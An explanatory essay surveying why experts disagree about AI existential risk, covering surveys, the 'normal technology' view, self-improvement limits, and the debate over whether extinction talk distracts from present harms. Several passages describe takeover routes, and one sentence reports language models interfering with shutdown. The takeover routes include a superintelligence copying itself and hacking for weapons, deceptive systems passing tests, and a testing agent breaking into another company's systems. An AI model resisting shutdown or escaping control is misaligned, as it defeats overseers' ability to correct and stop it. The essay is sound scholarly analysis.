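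Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, examined why experts disagree about P(doom), an informal name for a person's estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction or a similar disaster. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine-learning papers, and analysed 111 responses. About two-thirds came from academics, 16% from people in industry and 9% from AI safety researchers.

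Their beliefs tended to fall into two groups. Some saw AI as a controllable tool and were likely to agree that future systems won't have goals of their own, that we can always switch them off, and that people overstate the catastrophic risks. Others saw it as an uncontrollable agent and expected advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control.

Field also asked how well people knew certain ideas from AI safety. Instrumental convergence is central to the argument that AI could cause extinction, but only 21% said they knew it well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. People who knew it better were less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated. Similarly, among people who knew about "scalable oversight", the study of how to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% thought we can always switch off a misbehaving AI, compared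 with 41% of the rest.

Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. That may be true, but the evidence is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that the risks are overstated was only 0.23, so each accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. Worry could also explain the knowledge, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety. And the sample included about ten safety researchers, who know these terms because of their jobs and were much more worried than everyone else. People who know a theory's terms are probably more likely to believe it even when it is false, so the correlation isn't evidence that the worry is justified.

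A small experiment in the same survey is more informative. Field gave each participant one of four short texts at random, so prior interest couldn't explain a difference between the groups. One text was by Stuart Russell, two were other warnings about technology, and the fourth was a news article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but not enough to rule out chance. This counts against the idea that sceptics would change their minds if they heard the argument, although a few minutes' reading is a weak test and only 87 people completed it.

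Many researchers have the opposite suspicion. In an AI Impacts survey, Grace and colleagues asked 671 of them how far people's concerns about future AI come from misunderstanding AI research, and 55% said "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". So people on each side can point to something the other side hasn't studied, but that doesn't settle who is right about the risk.

There was more agreement on what to do. In Field's survey, 77% thought technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, although 43% thought people overstate those risks. At least a fifth must have held both views, which are compatible because someone can think a danger is exaggerated and still want engineers to guard against it.

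### What the disagreement is about

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026, first posted December 2025) studied the reasons people give for their views on AI risk. They used three language models to analyse what guests said about the subject in 493 episodes of the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, an interview series. The models broke each guest's argument into premises, filled in those the speaker had left unstated, and labelled the premises as definitions, current facts, forecasts, claims about causes, or values. Two people checked 200 of these reconstructions, and neither had any reservation about 196 of them.

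Pairing every optimistic argument about existential risk with every pessimistic one by a different speaker then gave 9,182 pairs. In 82% of them the two conclusions contradicted each other, and the models identified the premises at the root of the conflict. About 40% of these root disagreements were over causes, 26% over forecasts, 19% over current facts and only 11% over values, although current facts made up nearly 39% of the premises.

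One of the pairs is Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, and computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Field cites LeCun as putting the chance of catastrophe below 1% and Yampolskiy at 99%. Both treat human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve slowly enough for safety measures to keep up and whether well-behaved AI systems could contain the damage from a bad one. LeCun points out that people have always developed countermeasures to new technologies. Yampolskiy replies that this record doesn't help if people can't recover from the first failure.

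This fits the surveys fairly well. If people disagreed mainly about how bad extinction would be, we would expect their estimates of its probability to be closer together than 0% and 70%. But podcast guests are not a sample of AI researchers, and many of them are company heads or public figures with a position to defend. Koçak and colleagues point out that the reasons people give in public may not be the ones that convinced them.

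If they are right, new evidence could narrow some of the disagreement. Over the next few years, researchers can see whether AI systems improve gradually and whether safety methods keep up. It will be much harder to learn whether people could recover from a serious loss of control, which is the question LeCun and Yampolskiy disagree about most.

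## Why do many researchers find the catastrophic claims unconvincing?

The most detailed sceptical case comes from two computer scientists who compare AI to electricity and expect it to keep improving. They argue that this needn't lead to catastrophe, because an AI system can be very capable without having much power.

### Capability is not power

The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Princeton professor Arvind Narayanan and his colleague Sayash Kapoor, came out two weeks after *AI 2027*, and people often discuss the two as rivals. Ezra Klein's October 2026 interview with Narayanan was titled *Intelligence Isn't Power*, which fairly summarizes the essay's argument.

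Narayanan and Kapoor divide technological change into four stages. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people and firms decide to use them, and finally organisations, laws and habits adapt. The last stages are slow even when the first is fast. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity barely showed up in productivity figures. Factories gained little from it until their owners redesigned them around the production line.

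Change is slowest where mistakes can do serious harm. The company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that had done well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in real hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. The game-playing program AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself, but developers of self-driving cars needed more than two decades because they couldn't let the cars learn by crashing.

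Narayanan and Kapoor define power as the ability to change one's environment. People today have almost the same bodies and brains as their distant ancestors but far more power, because they have better knowledge and tools. AI is one of those tools, so the two argue for comparing AI alone with people who use AI. A human partner adds almost nothing to AI in chess, but they think few important tasks are like chess.

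They would therefore focus mainly on preventing capable systems from gaining power, rather than on giving powerful systems the right goals. They recommend methods that engineers already use. An AI system should have access only to what it needs for its task, its actions should be reversible where possible, and automatic circuit breakers should stop it when something looks wrong. Auditors can test it before release, and simpler, more reliable systems can monitor it afterwards.

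Narayanan and Kapoor also expect reckless designs to fail early. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down long before anyone let it run a factory. Careless companies can also lose out in the market. Waymo, the most cautious of the large self-driving companies, became the leader, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that market pressure hasn't worked for social media, where it is much harder to prove what caused a harm.

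This argument is strong for ordinary accidents but weaker against Yudkowsky and Soares. A car company can learn from a crash, but they worry about a failure that leaves nobody to learn from it. A system that deliberately behaved well until it had enough power would also pass the paperclip test. Narayanan and Kapoor treat such deception as an engineering problem, and point out that developers can look inside a system and use other AI to catch deception. They may be right, but researchers can't yet detect it reliably.

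### Does danger have to wait for adoption?

Slow adoption across the economy doesn't protect against a small group that adopts AI early. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, treats biosecurity as the most concrete catastrophic risk. One group with a capable model and a laboratory might be able to make a pathogen, even if most hospitals had not yet adopted AI. Narayanan and Kapoor would try to stop such a group when it ordered its materials, as governments should be doing anyway.

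Governments could also remove barriers to AI adoption. *Existential and/or Normal Technology* points out that in the *AI 2027* scenario, the United States and China set up special economic zones without many of the rules that slow adoption. *Lab vs. Life* notes that superintelligence in that scenario emerges in a research laboratory in relative isolation, so it wouldn't matter much how long law firms took to adopt AI.

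Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis because much of it is secret and it raises different problems. This is a big gap in an argument about power, because an army has more power to hand over to AI than a law firm does, and more reason to hurry if it thinks an enemy is doing the same.

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 also poses a problem for them. They hold that risks arise mainly when people deploy AI, but that agent was still in testing when it broke into another company's systems. Better isolation of the test environment is the kind of ordinary control they recommend, so the incident is stronger evidence against their view of when risks arise than against their remedies.

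### How the normal technology view has fared

The evidence on adoption can be read as showing that AI is spreading quickly or slowly. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, which people often cite as proof that AI is spreading at record speed. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor reply that it apparently took another year to gain the next 100 million. Almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours.

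*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that such figures "cut both ways". They could mean that adoption is slow, or they could be the start of a J-curve, in which a new technology does little for productivity while firms reorganise around it and then raises it substantially. Supporters of rapid adoption add that a sufficiently capable system, unlike the dynamo, could help firms reorganise.

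In the 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor also made two predictions that are easier to check. They said AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting has narrowly held so far. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters and the ten best AI systems effectively tied on questions from May to August. About a year earlier, the professionals had been far ahead. On persuasion, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was nearly three times as good as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Narayanan and Kapoor had said in advance that charity was a poor test, because people often give willingly. They can reasonably say that nobody has refuted their prediction,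 but it is hardly reassuring that AI can persuade people this well.

Large gains in capability don't refute the rest of their view, because it concerns what happens after the gains. In the guide they insist that people shouldn't adopt their view because a model disappoints or abandon it because of a breakthrough. But they say in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. By July 2026 this condition was part of the main argument. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk to machine-learning researchers in Seoul, said the framework was correct "unless and until" something like self-improvement broke the pattern.

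In a later note on a chart of how much of its research Anthropic has automated, Narayanan argues that people can stay in control without checking every task, as long as they remain involved at enough points in the process. He thinks that control could fail under "full" self-improvement, in which AI designs its successors with no people involved. He would rather regulators focused on this than on the amount of computing power in a training run. So the best-known sceptics and the people they criticise now agree that full self-improvement, at least, is something to watch for.

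### Limits of language models

Other objections concern what intelligence is. Narayanan and Kapoor deny that anyone can place mice, humans and machines on a single scale of intelligence. Yann LeCun told Lex Fridman in 2024 that language models lacked four things an intelligent being needs: an understanding of the physical world, lasting memory, reasoning and planning. In September 2026 the computer scientist Cal Newport wrote in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that Anthropic and OpenAI are unable to create superintelligent AI.

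LeCun's claim about reasoning has become harder to defend. OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem is hard to describe as anything but reasoning. His defenders could answer that it took a huge team of agents and a proof checker, not a language model by itself. That distinction matters to someone designing the next kind of AI, but safety depends on what the whole system can do.

Producing a proof doesn't test a system's understanding of the physical world, so some of LeCun's list still holds. A system can also settle a famous problem in mathematics and still fail at work that many people find easy, which supports the idea that intelligence isn't one quantity. But the argument for catastrophe doesn't have to assume that it is. Carlsmith's version, for example, doesn't require a machine that is better than people at everything.

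In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2022), the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon question whether the argument for catastrophe uses one consistent idea of intelligence. They argue that the claim that a machine will outthink people at everything requires a broad idea of intelligence, which includes the ability to reflect on goals and revise them. But the orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, uses a narrow idea of intelligence as skill at reaching goals. The argument is invalid if it switches between the two, because a broadly intelligent machine might reconsider turning the world into paperclips, while a narrowly intelligent one might not outthink people at everything.

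Proponents can avoid this by using the narrow idea throughout. They then need separate evidence that skill at reaching goals is enough to defeat people who can also reflect on their goals. It might be, since winning a conflict doesn't require questioning why one is fighting.

### Would a machine want to take over?

The psychologist Steven Pinker argues in *Enlightenment Now* that being smart is not the same as wanting something. LeCun similarly argues that the urge to dominate evolved in social species such as chimpanzees and baboons and is missing in orangutans, which are clever but mostly solitary, so nobody has to build it into a machine.

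Pinker's premise is almost the same as Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. Bostrom uses it to argue that intelligence won't make a machine good, and Pinker uses it to argue that intelligence won't make a machine bad. Both are right about that, so the premise can't settle the dispute. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, ties intelligence to good values, which Pinker keeps separate. In an interview quoted in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, she called the idea that AI could destroy humanity "very unlikely and speculative", and said she doesn't believe a superintelligence would fail to care about human values. Pinker therefore needs evidence that developers will avoid giving machines dangerous goals, while Mitchell needs evidence that good values come with intelligence.

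The usual reply is instrumental convergence, the idea that a machine with no urge to dominate would still have reason to seek power if power would help it achieve its goals. Gallow's analysis suggests that this depends on what those goals are, and so on how the machine is trained.

The experiments on misbehaviour provide a little evidence about whether AI would seek power, while the achievements of 2026 in mathematics and cryptography provide none. Some language models interfered with a shutdown to finish a list of problems, though they have no evolutionary history of fighting for rank. So the absence of an evolved urge doesn't guarantee that a machine will let people stop it. But finishing a list of problems is a very small ambition, and nobody has found a model with a lasting desire for power.

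LeCun's case for optimism rests on countermeasures as well as motives, according to an argument Koçak and colleagues extracted from the same interview. He says that each person will in future have an AI assistant at least as smart as any AI that tries to manipulate them, and that it will block the attempt as a spam filter blocks junk mail. He also says that breakthroughs will spread through the industry too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead. That would help against a single dominant system, but it would do less against a pathogen, because attackers would get the breakthroughs too and an AI assistant can't stop a virus from infecting people.

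Some critics attack the idea's origins. *AI as Social Technology* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2026) traces today's debate to 1990s science fiction, particularly Vernor Vinge's, and calls it a scandal that this "dream" still shapes discussion. The paper may be right about how the idea spread, but I. J. Good had published the central argument in 1965, and an idea's origin doesn't show whether it is true.

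### Diminishing returns to self-improvement

El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, notes that *AI 2027* and Yudkowsky and Soares's book both argue that an intelligence explosion will lead to superintelligence that is lethally misaligned. If the explosion never happens, people have far more time to deal with the other problems.

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that AI will rapidly improve itself until it is far more intelligent than humans. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), he argues that a process can only go as fast as its slowest part, that adding computing power tends to bring smaller and smaller gains, and that good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. For example, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling the number of components on a computer chip took more than 18 times as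 many researchers as it had in the early 1970s.

Diminishing returns don't rule out an explosion, however, because better AI also means more research. Suppose that the first doubling of AI's ability takes a year and that each doubling also doubles the amount of research AI can do. If every doubling takes three times as much research as the one before, it will take one and a half times as long. The second will take 18 months and the third 27, and progress will fade. If every doubling takes only one and a half times as much research, it will take three-quarters as long as the last, and any number of doublings will fit into four years:

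1 + ¾ + (¾)² + … = 4

Ideas get harder to find in both cases. The outcome depends on whether the difficulty grows faster than the research, and nobody knows whether it does for AI.

Evidence from 2026 suggests that AI helps its developers, but that much of this help doesn't turn into faster overall progress. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each produce about eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. METR's estimate implies that AI has made the company's overall progress only about 1.7 times as fast. The two figures use different baselines, and code is a crude measure of work, but the gap is so large that some of it is probably real. *Lossy self-improvement* (Lambert, 2026) defends roughly this position, arguing that self-improvement is real but won't lead to a fast takeoff.

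Narayanan thinks people mistake the automation of tasks for the automation of research. Many software teams now have AI write nearly all their code, but they still need people and release software only moderately faster. He also points out that individual scientists have become more productive while collective progress has, by most measures, slowed. If everyone asks similar AI models for ideas, the ideas may become more alike.

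In direct tests, AI models have fallen well short of human researchers. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked recent models to come up with a new training method. They compared the results with a method that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen, in which an AI system teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The models' best efforts achieved 15% of that method's gains, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The figure could be different for another method. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, report that expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected papers that AI agents had written after doing open-ended research.

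According to Kapoor and colleagues, AI is improving very fast at tasks where success can be checked quickly, and the gap between these and open-ended tasks is widening. If they are right, AI could continue to speed up the testing of new methods without being much good at thinking of them. But this evidence shows only what AI could do in 2026, and sceptics who relied on things AI couldn't do have often been proved wrong in the past few years.

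METR's report also calls for some caution. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, points out that Anthropic commissioned it and was about to sell shares to the public at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion. Even if METR is right, a single doubling in speed is consistent with both of the cases above. Thorstad's objection makes a sudden intelligence explosion less likely, but it does little to weaken arguments like Carlsmith's, which never relied much on one.

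### Are extinction probabilities too unreliable to use?

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), by Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that a trustworthy probability comes either from many similar past events, as with car insurance, or from a precise model, as with poker odds. There are no past cases of AI causing human extinction and no tested theory of how likely it is, so the estimates are only personal judgements, and they often differ by factors of ten or more. This objection doesn't depend on how dangerous AI is, and Narayanan and Kapoor repeat it in *AI as Normal Technology*.

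Nor does a good record on other questions show that someone can judge tiny chances well. One common way to score a forecast is to square the gap between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose one person gives a disaster a 1% chance, another gives it 0.01%, and it doesn't happen:

0.01² = 0.0001 and 0.0001² = 0.00000001

Both scores are nearly perfect, even though one person thought the disaster was a hundred times as likely as the other did. Finding out who was right would take thousands of similar questions, which will never exist for extinction.

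To decide whether a restriction on AI is worthwhile, a government must also consider whether it would help and what harm it might do, as well as the probability of extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor think that limiting powerful AI to a few companies could make catastrophe more likely, since a flaw in one widely used model would then affect everyone. They also object on moral grounds that a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

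"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true chance may be zero and further research could show this. Its example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, until better measurements effectively ruled that out. A speculative risk in this sense can still be serious, and astronomers were right to keep watching the asteroid.

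One reply is that governments often have to act without good numbers. No two nuclear powers have ever fought a nuclear war, so there are no past cases from which to estimate that risk either. Countries still spend a lot trying to prevent one. Choosing to do nothing about AI because nobody can calculate the risk can also be a mistake.

Narayanan and Kapoor favour measures that would be useful whatever AI turns out to be, such as early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and a duty to report dangerous incidents. Supporting these measures doesn't require an estimate of how likely superintelligence is. But Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to encourage competition and the release of open models, which anyone can download and run, and they admit that this could make a superintelligence harder to control. Recommending it, even cautiously, makes sense only for someone who thinks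 such a superintelligence is fairly unlikely. People who want to ban superintelligence have to make the opposite judgement, so both sides need a rough idea of the odds.

Events in 2026 gave forecasters better evidence about how fast AI is improving, but no better basis for estimating whether people would lose control of it or recover if they did. The objection is still a good reason not to use a figure like 5% in a cost-benefit calculation as if it came from an insurance table, but it isn't a reason to think the true figure is lower.

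### Could people stop it in time?

Pinker's advice to anyone worried about an all-powerful, malevolent computer is "don't build one". In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Torben Swoboda and colleagues turn this line of thought into a formal argument:

1. A superintelligence could threaten humanity only after several checkpoints: people would have to build it, give up control of the resources it needs, automate the whole economy, give it access to terrible weapons, and fail to switch it off.
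2. At each checkpoint, people have a chance to intervene.
3. So people can prevent the catastrophe by making the right decisions.

The AI researcher Blake Richards and colleagues argued in 2023 that a superintelligence would want to keep people alive because it would depend on them for electricity and chips, much as people depend on plants for oxygen. They said this would change only if machines ran the whole economy, which they considered a long way off. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, suggested in 2016 that people would notice what was happening and turn the computers off. By 2023 he was warning of existential risk, though from malicious people rather than a superintelligence.

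Swoboda and colleagues think the later checkpoints would fail because a superintelligence could earn money on financial markets, get weapons by hacking, and copy itself to many places before anyone tried to turn it off. This reply reaches its conclusion a little too easily, because it assumes a machine that can do almost anything. A power switch and a locked door might work quite well against a system that was better than people at some things and worse at others.

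The earliest checkpoint is the most promising, but it works only if people recognise a dangerous system before finishing it and then agree not to finish it. Swoboda and colleagues doubt that people would do either. Models have gained abilities that their developers didn't predict, and no leading laboratory joined the pause that the Future of Life Institute proposed in 2023. One of the paper's authors works for that institute, so he has a stake in the example, but nobody disputes that the laboratories didn't join.

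A simpler problem with the argument is that hardly anybody denies its conclusion, that people *can* prevent the catastrophe. Yudkowsky and Soares agree with Pinker that the way to avoid being killed by a superintelligence is not to build one, but they don't expect companies and governments to hold off unless someone makes them. To show that the risk is low, the argument would also need the premise that people will probably make good use of their chances to prevent the catastrophe.

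Critics who blame human frailty come close to denying that premise. On their view, the danger lies in careless, greedy or malicious people rather than in clever machines. The roboticist Noel Sharkey spoke of "the natural stupidity of believing the hype". Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument like this:

1. AI can threaten human existence only in combination with human frailty.
2. If so, people can reduce the threat by reducing the relevant frailties.
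3. There are good reasons to do that anyway.
4. So there is little need to spend much on studying superintelligence or an AI takeover.

The last step follows only if work on frailty makes the other work unnecessary, and Swoboda and colleagues see no reason to accept that. Finding out which human mistakes matter most might require studying how a takeover could happen, just as preventing plane crashes requires studying crashes as well as tired pilots.

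The first premise also has a problem. Several research teams could each act sensibly and still make discoveries that become dangerous when somebody combines them. The premise is false if this doesn't count as human frailty. If it does count, then so does every disaster involving technology, and the premise no longer helps anyone decide what to do.

The two arguments also weaken each other. People as careless as the frailty argument suggests will waste many of their checkpoints, but if people are wise enough to use them, frailty isn't the main problem. It is sensible both to keep the means of stopping a machine and to worry about who is running it, but neither argument supports the conclusion that research on a takeover is unnecessary.

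### Denying the risk, lowering it or declining to measure it

Only a few of these objections deny the risk altogether. Newport argues that today's leading companies can't build a machine capable of taking over, but his claim depends on limits that AI has kept passing. Pinker's and LeCun's point about motives would also rule out the risk if it showed that no machine will ever resist people unless someone designs it to, but the shutdown experiments count against this strong form of their point. Müller and Cannon argue that the case for catastrophe is invalid, which doesn't show that its conclusion is false.

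Most of the other objections lower the risk, possibly by a lot, without removing it. Slow adoption, ordinary controls, diminishing returns and LeCun's countermeasures all give people more time or more ways to recover, and checkpoints help to the extent that people use them. Someone persuaded by these objections to halve the third and fifth probabilities in Carlsmith's calculation would get a result of 1.3% instead of about 5%. Whether that is small depends on what people think they should do about a one-in-eighty chance of permanent disempowerment. The frailty argument is harder to classify because it affects who is to blame more than how likely a catastrophe is.

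The objection to extinction probabilities is the only one that isn't about how large the risk is. It applies to low estimates as much as to high ones, so LeCun's estimate of less than 1% is no better founded than Yampolskiy's 99%. A critic who uses this objection to dismiss a high estimate can't then present a low one as established fact.

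## Does talk of extinction draw attention away from present harms?

The distraction argument holds that warnings of extinction take attention and resources away from harms AI already causes. This is a claim about the effects of the warnings, so it could be right or wrong whether or not the danger is real. According to Techdirt, Narayanan called the March 2023 letter's questions "nonsense", but he also tweeted that year that they were "valid long-term concerns" which people had "repeatedly strategically deployed to divert attention from present harms".

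### Which harms, and who is to blame

On 31 March 2023, Gebru, Bender and two colleagues replied to the Future of Life Institute's letter, which had cited their paper *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. Their *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (2023) said the letter's hypothetical risks belonged to "a dangerous ideology called longtermism", which puts great moral weight on the far future. They wanted people to look instead at companies that exploit workers and take data without permission, the flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands.

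They held the companies responsible, writing that "accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders". Describing a program as a mind, they argued, makes it seem that the program acted, rather than the firm that chose to sell it. They asked for laws requiring companies to label synthetic media, document and disclose their training data and model designs, and answer for what their products generate. They also wanted a say for the people affected, such as gig workers, artists whose work companies had taken, and workers traumatised by filtering the systems' output. Margaret Mitchell, one of the four, said in the Reuters article *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have".

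Gebru and colleagues overstate when they write that the letter "addresses none of the ongoing harms." The letter asked about machine-made propaganda and called for liability and watermarks, and they welcomed the call for watermarks. But it did leave out harms to workers and artists.

In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, a former longtermist, argue more broadly that the drive to build AGI has its roots in twentieth-century eugenics. The acronym covers seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They trace the link to eugenics through transhumanism, the project of using technology to enhance human beings, which eugenicists first developed. In a 2023 conversation that Truthdig published as *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres said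 that AI "doomers" and those who want to speed AI up share much the same vision of a technological utopia, and differ mainly over how likely AGI is to kill everyone first.

For Gebru and Torres, building AGI and warning about it are parts of one project. Jaiswal's (2025) summary of their paper explains how they connect this project to present harm. Engineers can't design proper tests for a system that is supposed to do everything, because nobody can say what it should and shouldn't be used for. Building it also uses a lot of energy and huge datasets that nobody has examined. If a company presents this work as a safety project, it can claim to be protecting humanity's future while avoiding responsibility for the unsafe products it sells now.

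The point that I. J. Good's machine would be hard to test doesn't depend on the historical link to eugenics, which is more open to dispute. In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, Brennan questions whether the label is informative. It covers people with opposite aims, since Yudkowsky wants nobody to build superintelligence and Altman runs a company that is trying to build it. Gebru and Torres accept that not everyone working on AGI holds these views.

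In *The AI Con* (2025), the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, who works at Gebru's institute, describe a forum in late 2023 at which Senator Chuck Schumer asked the guests for their p(doom) and got answers from 0 to 90%. Bender and Hanna call such talk "a ruse to keep us focused on imaginary scenarios", and blame a few well-placed companies that profit from other people's work and data.

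Critics cite specific present harms. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his young daughters in 2020 because a facial recognition system had matched his driving licence to footage of another man stealing. In 2023 they held Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for eleven hours after a similar error. Teenagers use "undressing" apps to make fake pornography of their classmates. In Gaza, the Israeli army used a system called The Gospel to expand its list of targets.

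The companies that sold or trained these systems share the blame with the police who trusted a match and the army that chose the targets, so better rules for AI companies would address only part of what Bender and Hanna describe. Bender was still making the argument in May 2026. Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) reports that she told the BBC that month that the companies' warnings were "part of this pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power".

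### When does one worry crowd out another?

"Distraction" could mean that ordinary people care less about present harms, that journalists write less about them, that funders pay for less work on them, or that legislators do less about them. Any of these could be true without the others.

Arguments that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms all depend on whether attention is limited. Suppose a parliamentary committee used to hold ten hearings a year on AI, all about present harms. If it holds thirty after the warnings, twelve of them about extinction, the share on present harms falls from 100% to 60%, but the number rises from ten to eighteen. If it has time for only ten hearings and gives four to extinction, the number on present harms falls from ten to six. Critics often point to a falling share, which happens in both cases.

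In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct one version of the distraction argument, in which talk of extinction increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, and turns public discussion and legislation towards the future. Funding for generative AI did rise along with such talk, growing nearly eightfold in 2023 to $25.2 billion. Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence that the talk caused this growth, and suggest that ChatGPT explains both the investment and the worry about extinction. That seems right for most of the investment, though the talk could still have had a smaller effect.

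### What people think after reading about extinction

The best evidence is about individuals. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans recruited in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. The participants came from Prolific, a website where people sign up for studies, and the samples were balanced for gender and political ideology.

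Three groups each read five headlines with a few lines of text. One group read about existential threats from AI, another about its immediate dangers, and the third about its benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' headlines would differ in subject but not in style.

Participants then rated the risks. In the first study, Hoes and Gilardi asked about AI's "capability" to cause each problem, but this question didn't separate whether AI could cause it from whether it would. In the second, they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. They used all three measures in the third. The table shows the effect of reading the existential headlines.

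| What people rated | Study and scale | Change in points | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 (1–5) | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 (1–5) | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 (1–10) | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1 (1–5) | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 (1–5) | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 (1–10) | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 2 (1–10) | +0.36 | 0.37 |
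| | 3 (1–10) | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 2 (1–10) | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 (1–10) | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their p-values because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests a few p-values will be small by chance.

The existential headlines made people somewhat more inclined to think AI could cause a catastrophe. They didn't make people think AI was less able or less likely to cause immediate harms, and in the first study they had a small effect in the opposite direction. Only the 0.42-point fall in the second study suggests distraction, and it narrowly missed statistical significance at the usual 0.05 level. It didn't recur in the larger third study. The unadjusted p-value there (0.45) implies a margin of error of about 0.3 points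 either way, so a fall of 0.2 points is still possible but one of 0.4 is not very plausible.

In every group, people thought AI was more able and more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, but they rated the impact of the two about equally. They probably didn't think biased software was as bad as the end of humanity, so the impact ratings may not be a good measure of how bad people think something would be.

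The essay *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* concludes from these experiments that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more cautious, telling the University of Zurich that discussing long-term risks does "not automatically" make people less alert to present ones.

Her wording fits the evidence better. Participants read a few headlines once, and the studies did not follow them through a year of alarming news. Participants could also give both dangers high ratings, so they didn't have to choose between them. The first two studies included a ranking, which comes closer to forcing a choice, but Hoes and Gilardi used the separate ratings to test the distraction claim.

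Institutions have to choose between priorities. A minister has one summit to host, and a foundation can't give the same money to two laboratories. A few influential people could also redirect a government's agenda without changing public opinion. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, similarly treat the experiments as evidence that talk of extinction doesn't distract individuals, but leave open whether it affects agendas, funding and regulation.

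### Newspapers and money

*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) offers a partial test of this question for the media. Two people independently classified 400 sentences about AI and danger, half from before ChatGPT's release and half from after. The share that presented AI as the source of danger rose from 35% to 64% by one person's count, and from 31% to 67.5% by the other's. The share that described vague or very broad threats roughly doubled, to 28% and 30.5%. Sentences about particular dangers, such as fraud, also became more common.

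If vague dread had replaced reporting on actual harm, we would see the opposite. But a vague threat isn't necessarily extinction, and fraud is not Gebru and Bender's main complaint. More stories about fake emails don't help people harmed in other ways, such as those the police have wrongly arrested.

The evidence on funding is thinner. Gebru said in the Truthdig conversation that people in her field used to laugh at warnings about superintelligence. Then effective altruists, who try to calculate how to do the most good with their money, moved to the forefront of AI funding. She felt they were "actually preventing" her from doing her job. She is well placed to know what happened to her own work, but one researcher's experience isn't enough to show what happened across the field.

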